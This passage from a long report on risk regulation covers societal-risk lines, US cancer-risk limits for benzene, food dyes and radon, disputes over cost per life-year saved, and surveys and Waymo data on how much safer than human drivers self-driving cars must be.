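The inconsistency appears when the same change to two plants reverses which one does better against the line. The first plant's only possible accident would kill 10 people and has exactly the permitted chance, 10 in 10,000 a year. The second plant's only possible accident would kill 100 and has a chance of 1.2 in 10,000 a year, when the line permits 1. The first plant passes and the second fails. If both plants then acquire a new hazard, an accident that kills 10 people with a chance of 5 in 10,000 a year, the first plant is 50 per cent over the limit, while the second is still only 20 per cent over.

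Whether a plant meets the limit also depends on what counts as one site. HSE treats everything a company controls in one place as a single activity, and treats a whole pipeline as one too. Two neighbouring plants just under the limit would pass if they had different owners but fail if one company bought both, though the danger to the town would be the same. The limit also doesn't cap the total risk across the country. If 100 sites were exactly at HSE's limit, Britain could expect an accident with 50 or more deaths about every 50 years.

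Evans and Verlander would instead have regulators minimise the average harm from accidents. Large accidents could still be given extra weight, but someone would have to choose that weight openly. However, a low average can hide a possible catastrophe that a line would reveal. Defenders of a steep line can also argue that estimates are least reliable for the rarest accidents, so a margin for error is sensible there. That is fair, but the margin should then depend on how good the evidence is. A well-studied accident that could kill 1,000 may need a smaller margin than a poorly understood one that could kill 50.

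HSE came to prefer the expected number of deaths as its measure of societal risk. Its guidance for inspectors says that research had cast doubt on formulas that gave extra weight to large accidents. Large accidents could still count for more when inspectors decided how much a firm should spend. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes the official view that the test of gross disproportion should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". Jones-Lee and Spackman report that Britain's railway inspectors had a rough rule for this. Where the risk to each person was low, a precaution was worth taking if it cost up to one or two times the value of its benefit, or up to three times if an accident could also have wider effects on society.

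## Cancer-causing chemicals at work, at home and in the air

F-N lines are little help in regulating chemicals that cause cancer, because the victims die one at a time, often decades after exposure. Regulators usually limit each person's lifetime risk instead. American law bans food additives that cause cancer, however small the risk, but sets no binding limit on radon in private houses, which kills thousands of people a year. Both hazards cause cancer, so the type of harm can't explain the difference.

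### Benzene at work and in the air

Manufacturers use benzene to make plastics, rubber and detergents, and breathing it for years can cause leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, cut the amount allowed in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had no direct evidence that benzene caused leukaemia at 10 parts per million, but its policy was to presume that any level of a carcinogen is unsafe until clearly proven safe, and to set the lowest limit that industry could achieve.

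In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that "safe" does not mean free of risk, and that OSHA must find a significant risk before it regulates. He wrote that a 1 in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but that a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. He left OSHA to decide where to draw the line within the millionfold range in between. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, but OSHA has since treated 1 in 1,000 over a 45-year working life as a benchmark for significant risk.

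The 1978 limit may not have met this benchmark. According to one estimate submitted to OSHA, the change would save two lives every six years among 30,000 workers, or about 1 worker in 2,000 over a career. OSHA distrusted the estimate but said it could not calculate a precise one.

OSHA reinstated the limit of 1 part per million in 1987, this time with estimates of the risk. It estimated that exposure to 10 parts per million over a career would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with about 10 at 1 part per million. A worker at the present limit could therefore face ten times the risk in Stevens's example. His figure helps OSHA judge when it may regulate, but how strict it then makes the limit depends on what industry can feasibly achieve.

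The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the limits for people who live near factories. In 1987 a federal appeals court told it to first decide what risk is acceptable by looking only at health, and then set a standard with an "ample margin of safety". It may consider costs in the second step. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989) put numbers on both steps. EPA normally accepts a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 for someone who breathes the most polluted air near a plant, day and night, for 70 years. It then tries to bring as many people as possible below 1 in a million. Congress kept this approach when it rewrote the Clean Air Act in 1990.

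Dividing each lifetime risk by the years of exposure makes the figures comparable:

| Person at risk | Lifetime risk | Years | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker at OSHA's present benzene limit | 1 in 100 | 45 | 1 in 4,500 |
| Worker in Stevens's example | 1 in 1,000 | 45 | 1 in 45,000 |
| Most exposed neighbour, at EPA's usual limit | 1 in 10,000 | 70 | 1 in 700,000 |
| Other neighbours, at EPA's goal | 1 in a million | 70 | 1 in 70 million |

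The worker in Stevens's example faces about 16 times the yearly risk of the most exposed neighbour, and a worker at OSHA's present limit faces about 160 times the neighbour's risk. The real gap is probably wider, because hardly anyone spends 70 years at the most polluted spot, and because EPA's figures include all cancers while the workplace figures include only deaths.

The workplace law calls for protection "to the extent feasible", whereas the Clean Air Act required an ample margin of safety. Nobody chose the resulting ratio of 16. Workers also have some choice about the risk and are paid for taking it. Stevens added that employers can monitor the air, give medical tests and move unusually susceptible workers before they suffer permanent damage, none of which a factory normally does for its neighbours.

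The appeals court had also told EPA to consider which risks are acceptable "in the world in which we live", which is close to asking for revealed preference. EPA surveyed everyday hazards and found lifetime risks of early death ranging from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million. It concluded that no single factor could define an acceptable risk, so it treats 1 in 10,000 as a starting point and may reject a smaller risk if many people face it.

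Cost matters a lot in the second step. Plants making ethylbenzene and styrene, two ingredients of plastics, exposed some neighbours to a lifetime cancer risk of 2 in 100,000, which is 20 times EPA's goal. But they caused an estimated one cancer case nationwide every 300 years, and further controls would have cost $200,000 a year. Even if those controls had removed the whole risk, each case avoided would have cost $60 million. EPA required no further controls at these plants, but it tightened the rules for benzene storage tanks, where the highest risk could have reached 4 in 10,000.

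### Red dye and radon

Congress passed the Delaney Clause for food additives in 1958 and extended it to colourings in 1960. Under the clause, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may not treat an additive as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals that eat it, however small the risk.

In January 2025 the agency applied the clause to Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye used in sweets. Petitioners had supplied data showing that the dye causes cancer in male rats (FDA, 2025). The agency considered the rat tumours "of limited relevance to humans", according to the law firm Akin Gump's *FDA Announces Red No. 3 Ban*, but the clause made the dye unsafe as a matter of law. Food makers have until 15 January 2027 to stop using it, and makers of swallowed medicines until 18 January 2028.

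In the 1980s the FDA tried to soften the clause by arguing that it permits risks below 1 in a million. *Cancer risk management* (Travis, Richter and colleagues, 1987) examined 11 FDA decisions from 1980 to 1985 on carcinogens that can reach food indirectly, for example from packaging. In every case the agency set a standard but did not require anyone to reduce the existing risk. Later in 1987 a federal appeals court rejected the FDA's argument in a case about two dyes, although the agency had put the lifetime risk from one of them at no more than 1 in 19 billion.

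Congress has been more flexible when people wanted the product. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin, then the main artificial sweetener, after it caused cancer in rats. Congress blocked the unpopular ban and required a warning label instead. The FDA's upper estimate was 1,200 cancer deaths a year, which is a lifetime risk of about 1 in 2,700 averaged over the whole population. The true number could have been zero, and scientists later concluded that the rat tumours arose in a way that does not apply to humans. Congress also exempted pesticide residues from the clause in 1996.

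Radon is a radioactive gas that forms as uranium in the ground decays, and it can seep into houses and build up. EPA attributes about 21,000 American lung cancer deaths a year to it. About 2,900 of those people never smoked, but most were smokers, because smoking and radon together are much more dangerous than either alone. EPA advises people to repair a home if the level reaches 4 picocuries per litre of air. At that level, someone who has never smoked has about a 7 in 1,000 lifetime chance of dying from the radon, which is 70 times the limit EPA normally applies to a factory's most exposed neighbour.

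Yet no federal law makes homeowners test for radon or remove it. Some states require sellers to disclose what they know about radon in a house, or require builders to design new houses to keep it out, but most of the response is voluntary. When EPA (1988) proposed the approach for factories, it said it would not apply that approach to its other programmes.

The size of the risk can't explain this, and neither can novelty, since people can't see or smell radon and its effects take decades to appear. Radon is different because it is natural, so there is no polluter to regulate, and because owners can test and repair their own homes. A mandatory limit would also put the cost on millions of householders instead of a few companies. The argument that people can control the risk is weaker for tenants and children, who breathe the same air but usually can't order repairs.

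### How many people are exposed

The number of people at risk also affects the limit. Travis and colleagues reviewed 132 federal decisions on carcinogens, most of them from the early 1980s. They collected the estimates that officials had in front of them at the time, including the lifetime risk to the most exposed person, the number of people exposed and the number of cancers expected. The number exposed had no strong effect by itself, but the expected number of cancer deaths did. The table gives the lifetime risks to the most exposed person at which agencies' behaviour changed:

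| | Few deaths expected | Whole US population exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies always acted above | 4 in 1,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Agencies never acted below | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

Agencies were thus willing to tolerate 100 times as much risk per person in a small community as across the whole country. Even so, they could accept many more cancers when the exposure was national. A lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 among 10,000 people means one expected case, while 1 in a million among 230 million people means 230.

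EPA declined to limit radioactive emissions from plants that refine phosphorus, explaining that it expected very few deaths in total. It conceded that the danger to the nearest residents "might well have led to a decision to regulate" if that had been the only consideration. The NRC's safety goals, by contrast, do not depend on how many people live nearby.

Travis and colleagues had few public cases in which a small number of people faced a high risk, so they added 19 workplace decisions. Some of the apparent leniency towards small groups may therefore be leniency towards risks at work.

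Between the two boundaries, agencies regulated if a rule cost less than about $2 million per life saved and otherwise did not, though this finding rests on only 23 chemicals. Above the upper boundary, they regulated regardless of cost. The pattern resembles HSE's three zones, although no law prescribed it. EPA's 1989 policy adopted the two figures in the bottom row of the table.

### The cost of a year of life

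If agencies accept very different risks, they may also pay very different amounts to prevent a death. Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, collected published economic analyses of 587 American measures, from vaccinations to bans on asbestos products. They divided the net cost of each measure by the years of life it would save, and adjusted the original estimates where necessary to make them comparable. The median costs, in 1993 dollars, were:

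| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical care | $19,000 |
| Preventing injuries | $48,000 |
| Controlling toxic substances | $2.8 million |
| All 587 measures | $42,000 |

The median was $88,000 for OSHA's measures and $7.6 million for EPA's. One would expect roughly this gap if EPA tries to remove much smaller risks than OSHA does, because the last traces of a pollutant tend to be expensive to remove and harm few people.

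Tammy Tengs and John Graham, who directed the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, then asked how many years of life the same money could save if it funded the most cost-effective measures first. They had national figures for 185 of the measures and asked experts how widely each was used. According to Tengs's account for NCPA, a free-market think tank, these measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the money the other way would have saved 1.23 million years of life, and about 60,000 more lives annually. One of her examples was the phosphorus plants, which EPA had by then decided to regulate after all. The controls cost $5.4 million per year of life saved, compared with $236 for screening black newborns for sickle cell disease.

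Graham called the lost lives "statistical murder", and critics of regulation often quoted the figure of 60,000. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling objected that much of the money did not exist. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found that 90 of the 185 measures were environmental and that EPA had never put 79 of those into effect. Tengs said the study had assumed no use for only 20 of the 185. The study must therefore have counted at least 59 controls that no agency had required as partly in use, with money available to move elsewhere. Tengs replied that, according to the experts, some companies had adopted such controls voluntarily. That is hard to believe of controls costing millions of dollars per life-year. Heinzerling (2002), in *Reply to Dr. Tengs’ Response*, complained that Tengs and Graham still had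 not said which measures they meant.

The gains also had little to do with EPA. Heinzerling estimated that more than half came from medicine, and that shifting money within EPA's own programmes produced less than 2 per cent, or about 1,200 lives. Richard Parker, another law professor, reported in an article for the Center for American Progress that two of the 185 measures accounted for two-thirds of the 60,000 lives, and nine for 95 per cent. So the study found a few neglected ways to save many lives, but it is weak evidence that regulation in general was wasteful.

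Heinzerling also criticised Tengs and Graham for leaving out non-fatal illnesses and damage to wildlife, which are among the main reasons for controlling pollution. Another objection was that they discounted future benefits by 5 per cent for each year of delay, which makes preventing cancer look less worthwhile because the disease takes so long to develop. Suppose a rule prevents a death 20 years from now and gives the person 15 more years of life. At 5 per cent, those 15 years count as about four, so the cost per life-year nearly quadruples. But the median cost per life-year for toxic substances was almost 150 times the median for medicine, so discounting explains only a small part of the gap.

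A better explanation is that the list included many expensive proposals that agencies had turned down. If preventing a death saves four discounted life-years, $2.8 million per life-year comes to about $11 million per death, well above the $2 million limit that Travis and colleagues found agencies usually applied. Agencies would probably still reject the typical proposal today, because $11 million in 1993 is worth about $25 million now, and federal agencies value preventing a death at roughly $13 million.

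Parker's other main objection was that no common budget connects these measures. If a chemical company spends less on pollution control, the savings don't automatically pay for vaccinations. They could go to shareholders or lower prices. The figure of 60,000 lives was therefore an estimate of what a single national budget for saving lives could achieve, and the United States has no such budget. Someone can still argue on moral grounds for spending the same amount per life everywhere, and that argument doesn't depend on the disputed total.

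Parker's *The Empirical Roots of the 'Regulatory Reform' Movement* (2006) concluded that such errors are inherent in purely numerical scorecards and that analysts should abandon them. Graham, who reviewed federal regulations for the White House from 2001 to 2006, continued to defend weighing costs against benefits. Drawing on that experience, he argued in *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics* that the method also protects valuable safety rules, especially under a pro-business administration. EPA's rules on fine particles, the soot and dust that cause heart and lung disease, support his argument. White House reports in the 2010s attributed most of the measured benefits of major federal regulations to EPA's air-pollution rules, largely because cutting fine particles prevents so many deaths.

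## Self-driving cars and the safety people say they want

Most people put up with the risk of driving every day. A self-driving car exposes them to the same kind of accident, but a new technology controls the car instead of them. Researchers have surveyed people on how much safer than a human driver such a car would have to be for them to accept it. The best-known result is four to five times as safe, but the respondents in that survey also considered the death rate of ordinary driving unacceptable.

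### Four to five times as safe

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) devised the method in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* It relies on expressed preference but doesn't ask anyone to compare a machine with a human driver. The researchers randomly split 499 residents of Tianjin, China, into two groups. One group judged a series of death rates for human-driven cars, and the other judged the same rates for self-driving cars. A typical item stated that one person in 10,000 dies in road crashes each year. Respondents could answer "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept", and the researchers counted only the last two as acceptance.

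For each group, they plotted the share of people who accepted a death rate against the rate itself, and fitted a curve. The curve gives the death rate that any given share of people would accept. Dividing the accepted rate for human drivers by the accepted rate for self-driving cars shows how many times safer self-driving cars must be to satisfy the same share.

Liu, Wang and Vincent (2020), in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, took the survey to South Korea. Interviewers approached people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls, and 549 gave usable answers. The researchers set these beside the 499 answers from Tianjin, so only the Korean half of the comparison was new. For deaths, the Korean curves were:

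share accepting human drivers = −0.121 × ln(R) − 0.891

share accepting self-driving cars = −0.096 × ln(R) − 0.752

R is the yearly chance of death and ln is the natural logarithm. If the share is 0.5, R comes to about 1 in 100,000 for human drivers and 1 in 450,000 for self-driving cars, a ratio of 4.6. The researchers repeated the calculation for shares from 30 to 80 per cent, did the same for injuries and damage to property, and averaged the ratios:

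| Harm | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

The paper summarises the result for deaths as a need for self-driving cars to be 4 to 5 times as safe as human drivers, although the Korean average is slightly higher. That average covers a wide range. Self-driving cars had to be 3.0 times as safe to match human drivers' acceptance among 30 per cent of Koreans, and 8.7 times to match it among 80 per cent.

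### Most people rejected ordinary driving too

The respondents had read their own country's road statistics before they answered, but the death rate that half of them would accept from human drivers was still far below the actual one.

| Yearly chance of death | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual risk on the roads | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 5,300 |
| Half accept it from human drivers | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 480,000 |
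| Half accept it from self-driving cars | 1 in 450,000 | 1 in 2 million |

South Korea has about 51 million people, so its actual rate meant roughly 4,300 deaths a year. Half of the Koreans would accept no more than about 510 deaths a year from human drivers, or 110 from self-driving cars. The actual rate was therefore about 8 times the limit for human drivers and 38 times the limit for self-driving cars. In China, it was 90 and 376 times the corresponding limits.

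On the Korean curve, only about 24 per cent of people accepted human driving at its real death rate, although 71 per cent of the group that judged it held a driving licence. Liu and colleagues explain that people have to tolerate more risk than they call acceptable to get the benefits of cars. HSE draws the same distinction between tolerable and acceptable risks. Somebody could fairly describe a risk they tolerate as "hard to accept", yet that answer counted as a rejection in the survey.

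Measured against actual Korean driving, the curves imply that the headline figure of "four to five times as safe" is too low for most Koreans to accept, but higher than needed to match the acceptability of human driving today. A self-driving car five times as safe would carry a risk of about 1 in 59,000 a year, and by the curve only 30 per cent of Koreans would accept it. Being less than three times as safe would be enough to make it as acceptable as human driving is now.

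The Tianjin researchers had turned their results into three zones modelled on industrial safety rules such as HSE's. A self-driving car no safer than a human driver would be unacceptable. One that was four to five times as safe, preventing 75 to 80 per cent of deaths, would be tolerable. The broadly acceptable zone would begin at about a hundredfold improvement, close to the safety of trains and airliners, according to the Society for Risk Analysis in *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018). The 2020 paper keeps the zones but warns against using them directly as regulations, because a strict limit could hold back cars that would already save lives.

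### How a modest preference becomes a large ratio

The ratios are large partly because respondents reacted so weakly to changes in the death rate. A tenfold cut in the death rate raised acceptance of self-driving cars by only 22 percentage points in Korea and 17 in China. At a death rate of 1 in 100,000, about 50 per cent of Koreans accepted human drivers and 35 per cent accepted self-driving cars. Because acceptance rises so slowly as the death rate falls, closing that 15-point gap requires a death rate 4.6 times lower for self-driving cars. If people had been twice as sensitive to the death rate, the same gap would have produced a ratio of just over 2.

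Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people often struggle with very small numbers. Someone who treats 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million as much the same will flatten the curve, and so increase the ratio, even if they don't want more safety.

Some of the averages also depend on death rates that the survey didn't ask about. The lowest rate in the survey was 1 in 10 million, but the researchers calculated that the rate would have to fall to about 1 in 133 million for 80 per cent of Chinese respondents to accept self-driving cars. That would mean about ten road deaths a year in all of China. The researchers also discarded people who gave the same answer to most questions, which removes careless respondents but could also remove anyone who sincerely rejects every death rate.

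This casts little doubt on the direction of the result, because people were randomly assigned to the two groups and those who judged self-driving cars were less accepting in both countries. The size of the ratio is much less certain, and neither sample represents its country.

### Lower trust and greater fear

Liu and colleagues then tried to find out why people accept less risk from a self-driving car. They asked 292 Chinese students to imagine taking a taxi with the average safety of all human drivers. Some were told that a human was driving, and others that the car drove itself. The students rated, from 1 to 10, their fear, their trust in the driving and how acceptable the risk was. Another 273 students in Korea answered the same questions and also rated their willingness to ride.

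Both groups of students feared the self-driving taxi more, trusted it less and found its risk less acceptable. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor, pointed to trust as the explanation for the lower acceptance. Among the Chinese students, trust was 1.00 point lower for the self-driving taxi, and each point of trust was associated with 0.47 points of acceptance. Lower trust therefore accounts for about 0.47 points of the 0.73-point drop in acceptance. Among the Korean students, it accounts for 0.22 points of a 0.56-point drop. Fear did not explain a statistically significant part of the drop in either country.

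For willingness to ride, however, fear explained more of the drop among the Korean students (1.19 points) than trust did (0.39 points). Fear may therefore keep people out of a self-driving taxi even if they think its risk is acceptable. The affect heuristic, the idea that feelings drive judgements of risk, fits the students' reluctance to ride better than their judgement of the risk.

To check the figure of four to five times, the researchers gave 120 more Koreans a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe as the average driver. These were the average ratings in Korea:

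| | Human driver | Self-driving, equally safe | Self-driving, five times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 3.5 | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| Trust | 6.2 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| Acceptance of the risk | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Willingness to ride | 6.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 |

When the self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the human driver, people accepted and trusted it about as much, but still feared it much more. The remaining difference in willingness to ride was not statistically significant. This supports the earlier figure only loosely, because the researchers tested no level between equal safety and five times. The original gap in acceptance was barely large enough to detect, so a taxi two or three times as safe might also have shown no detectable difference from the human driver.

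The finding about trust also has a weakness. The students rated trust and acceptance in the same questionnaire, so the analysis can't show that one caused the other. The trust question also asked about the taxi's driving performance, which the scenario had just described as average. Students who gave low scores may not have believed that description. If so, they were judging a machine they thought was worse than a human driver, rather than demanding extra safety from one they knew to be as good. Better evidence could then raise acceptance without any change to the car.

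### Drivers who think they are better than average

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) looked for an explanation in how people see their own driving. They ran three studies with a total of 4,566 Americans. In the first, 1,745 people from a nationally representative panel gave the minimum safety at which they would take an Uber or Lyft ride, either in a self-driving car or with a human driver. They answered on a slider from 0 (the average driver's accident rate) to 100 (no accidents). Only 11 per cent would ride in a self-driving car that had 10 per cent fewer accidents than the average driver.

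The same people estimated how many accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66 per cent. Those who thought they were more than 10 per cent better than average had about a tenth of the odds of accepting a car that was 10 per cent safer. Belief in one's own skill predicted the answers better than age or sex did. Some of this link may come from the slider format, though, because a person who tends to push sliders to the right would give high answers to both questions.

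The MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* explains why it matters that people overestimate their driving skill. A car that is 10 per cent safer than average has nine accidents for every ten that average drivers have. An average driver would be safer in it, but a much better driver would be less safe. People who wrongly think they are much better than average will therefore turn down a car that would protect them.

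Most drivers could be right to think they are safer than average if a few bad drivers cause a large share of the accidents. Suppose that 10 per cent of drivers have 5.5 accidents each over some period and the other 90 per cent have 0.5 each. The average is 1, so a car that is 10 per cent safer than average has 0.9 accidents, which is more than nine in ten drivers have. A regulator could still approve the car because it beats the average, but it would save lives only if it replaced enough of the worst drivers.

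Shariff and colleagues avoided this problem in their second study by asking 896 people to rank themselves against other drivers. No more than half of drivers can be safer than the median driver, however accidents are distributed. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76 per cent of drivers, so many respondents must have been wrong. Psychologists call this the better-than-average effect and have found it for many skills besides driving.

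Drivers can think they are above average without being vain. Michael Roy and Michael Liersch found that people tend to use their own definitions of good driving, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When It Comes To Driving*. A cautious driver may value slowness and an aggressive one quick reactions, so both can rate themselves highly. Participants also expected other people to rate them about 10 per cent lower than they rated themselves. Shariff and colleagues asked specifically about safety, which leaves less room for personal definitions, but still some.

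Other surveys also found that people compare the car with themselves. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, surveyed American drivers online. Most wanted a self-driving car to be safer than they thought they were before they would feel reasonably safe in one or buy one, and most wanted the same before they would allow such cars on public roads, so they applied the standard to other people's choices too. Julian De Freitas, Stuti Agarwal and colleagues found that about 77 per cent of participants thought they drove better than automated vehicles, according to climateerinvest's *HBS* (2024), a blog's copy of a Harvard Business School article.

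If inflated self-confidence causes the high safety demands, correcting it should lower them. Shariff and colleagues tested this in their third study, with 1,925 online workers. They told half of them about the better-than-average effect, using driving as one example. This lowered the average self-ranking from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. It also lowered the standard people set for a human driver, but had no statistically significant effect on the standard for a self-driving car. So although people who rate themselves highly ask for safer self-driving cars, their self-confidence may not be the reason.

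### A mismatched question

In the third study, which gives the clearest comparison between people and machines, participants on average wanted a human driver to be safer than 68 per cent of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79 per cent. These figures are percentiles, so we can't convert them into a multiple such as "twice as safe" without knowing how accidents are spread among drivers.

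In the second study, which introduced the percentile scale, the question also doesn't match the answer scale. As printed in the paper, the question is how much safer than the average human a self-driving car would have to be before the respondent would buy one. The example given is that a car 50 per cent safer would cut a lifetime risk of death from 1 in 600 to 1 in 1,200. But respondents answer on a scale for the percentage of drivers the car must be safer than before they would ride in it.

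Someone who wanted the risk halved might well have answered 50, which the researchers would have recorded as being content with a car no safer than the median driver. Other people will have followed the wording of the scale, and nobody can tell the two kinds of answer apart. If the third study used the same question, its figures of 68 and 79 have the same flaw. The difference between them is more reliable than either figure, because any confusion probably affected both.

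People in these surveys could also ask for more safety without giving anything up. Moving the slider from 70 to 90 didn't raise the price of a ride or delay the cars by ten years. In their 1978 survey, Fischhoff and colleagues at least told people to take the cost into account. Without such an instruction, a high answer may reflect what people would like more than what they would require before accepting the cars.

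### Algorithm aversion and betrayal aversion

Shariff and colleagues attribute the higher standard for machines to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs as well as a human or better. Earlier experiments had found this aversion in predictions of students' performance and in medical diagnosis. In Shariff and colleagues' first study, it appeared clearly only at high levels of safety. When both were described as 90 per cent safer than average, the odds of people accepting a human driver were about twice the odds of their accepting a self-driving car, but at 10 per cent safer there was no significant difference.

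A few people had the opposite preference. In the second study, 19 respondents would have ridden in a self-driving car that ranked among the least safe drivers in the country, while only one would have ridden with a human driver that unsafe. The researchers suspect that the 19 were enthusiasts.

Algorithm aversion describes the pattern better than it explains it. One possible cause is lack of control. A review that Shariff and colleagues cite found that people trust an algorithm less when they have less control over its decisions, but a taxi passenger has little control over a human driver either. In the Noema essay *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the surgeon Jonathan Slotkin argues that forgiveness needs somebody who could have acted differently and can be held responsible, and that a machine's mistake often leaves nobody to forgive. That would explain harsh reactions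 after a crash, but it explains less clearly why people would demand a lower accident rate beforehand.

A related idea is betrayal aversion, the tendency to react especially badly when something meant to protect people causes the harm. Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff found in 2003 that people awarded larger punitive damages for a fire started by a smoke alarm than by a refrigerator. People also chose a vaccine with a 2 per cent chance of not working over one with a 1 per cent chance of not working and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing harm. Among 10,000 people, the vaccine they chose would leave 200 unprotected, while the other would leave 100 unprotected and harm one.

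Shariff and colleagues think the same could happen with self-driving cars, because companies advertise them as a way to save lives. They suggest the industry talk less about safety and more about convenience. But they didn't test betrayal aversion in their studies, and more recent British surveys suggest that modest safety gains can win a lot of support.

### British surveys since 2024

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. In December 2024 the consultancy DG Cities asked a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK whether they would use a car at various levels of safety relative to that standard. Suraci, in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, reports the results:

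| Safety compared with a careful and competent driver | Willing to use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| Equally safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | about 75% |

A majority of the British respondents would thus use a car only slightly safer than a careful and competent driver, whereas 11 per cent of Americans would ride in a car 10 per cent safer than average. The British respondents had a higher standard of comparison, since a careful and competent driver is presumably better than average. They also chose between descriptions in words, and "slightly safer" may sound more reassuring than "10 per cent".

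People were less demanding still when the question was about the country as a whole. O'Rourke (2025) reports in *Public has 'safety concerns' over Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* that support for the widespread use of self-driving cars rose from under half to nearly three-quarters if the cars cut deaths and serious injuries, or their severity, by just 5 per cent. People may set a lower standard for allowing a technology than for trusting their own lives to it, although most drivers in Nees's survey set a high standard for both. The question also presented the 5 per cent reduction as a fact, which left no doubt that the cars were safer. DG Cities did this work for a project that aims to bring self-driving cars to market, so an independent replication would be useful.

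Many respondents didn't know how dangerous the roads are. On average, they guessed that 11,402 people were killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023, but the official figure was 29,711. Someone who thinks human driving is much safer than it is may ask for a car "as safe as a human" but mean one considerably safer than human drivers are.

The government also commissioned DG Cities and two partners to hold six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and Norfolk. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) says most participants rejected the average driver as a standard. They accepted "careful and competent" once they understood it meant better than average. The share who called it a reasonable standard rose from 38 per cent before the workshops to 73 per cent afterwards. The phrase is already the legal test of whether a human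 is driving safely, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026).

After the workshops, 89 per cent of participants agreed that the same standard could apply to humans and machines, up from 55 per cent. This is compatible with the finding that people hold machines to a higher standard, because many participants wanted self-driving cars to match the best human drivers, and some expected them to make no mistakes. The organisers had presented "careful and competent" as a high standard, which probably increased support for it. The workshops were meant to explore people's reasoning, and 84 people can't represent the country.

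That reasoning had little to do with death rates. Participants described safe driving as anticipating hazards, choosing a sensible speed and being considerate to others. Asked which kind of evidence they would trust most, 35 picked independent certification or audits and 16 picked crash and injury records. Asking people to accept or reject 1 death in 450,000 therefore requires them to think about safety in an unfamiliar way.

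Opinions also depended on whether people drove. Most of the drivers in the workshops thought that most human drivers were careful and competent, but none of the Leicester non-drivers did. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) points out that researchers usually ask how risky people find self-driving cars, and seldom how risky they find the human drivers around them. It cites a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favourably than drivers did. Pedestrians don't give up any control when a computer replaces the driver of an approaching car.

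Nearly all these answers come from people imagining a car they had never used. Liu et al. and Shariff et al. both warn that experience could change the answers. Participants in the British workshops expected their own views to change, and said they would want much stronger proof of safety before the cars arrived than after the cars had become familiar.

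## Self-driving cars on the road

Waymo, a taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has carried the public in cars with nobody in the driver's seat since 2020. Its cars have now driven far enough that we can compare their safety with the levels people demanded in surveys. They already exceed most of those levels for injuries, but there is still too little evidence on deaths. Most Americans say they would be uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car.

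### Waymo's record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo counts their crashes, whoever was at fault, and compares them with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance on similar streets. These are its figures, with the counts worked back from the published percentages:

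| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 19 |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 5.6 |
| An airbag going off | 437 | 80 | 82% | 5.5 |

The last column is 1 divided by the share of crashes that remain. An 82 per cent reduction leaves 18 per cent, and 1/0.18 is about 5.6. Near 100 per cent, small changes in the percentage change the ratio a lot. For example, a 94 per cent reduction means 17 times as safe, and a 96 per cent reduction means 25 times. The figure of 19 is also based on only three crashes, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 7 to more than 90, even if chance is the only source of error.

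Liu and colleagues' figure of four to five times was for deaths. For injuries, their respondents wanted self-driving cars to be 2.4 times as safe in China and 4.0 times in South Korea, and Waymo's overall ratio of 5.6 is higher than both. But the ratio varies widely between cities (the rates are injury crashes per million miles):

| City | Human drivers | Waymo | Times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
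| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | 10 |
| Atlanta | 6.44 | 0.81 | 7.9 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.52 | 6.2 |
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 | 3.5 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 | 2.9 |

Most of this variation comes from the human drivers. Waymo's rate is fairly similar everywhere, but the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. How safe the cars look therefore depends heavily on how Waymo estimates the human rate.

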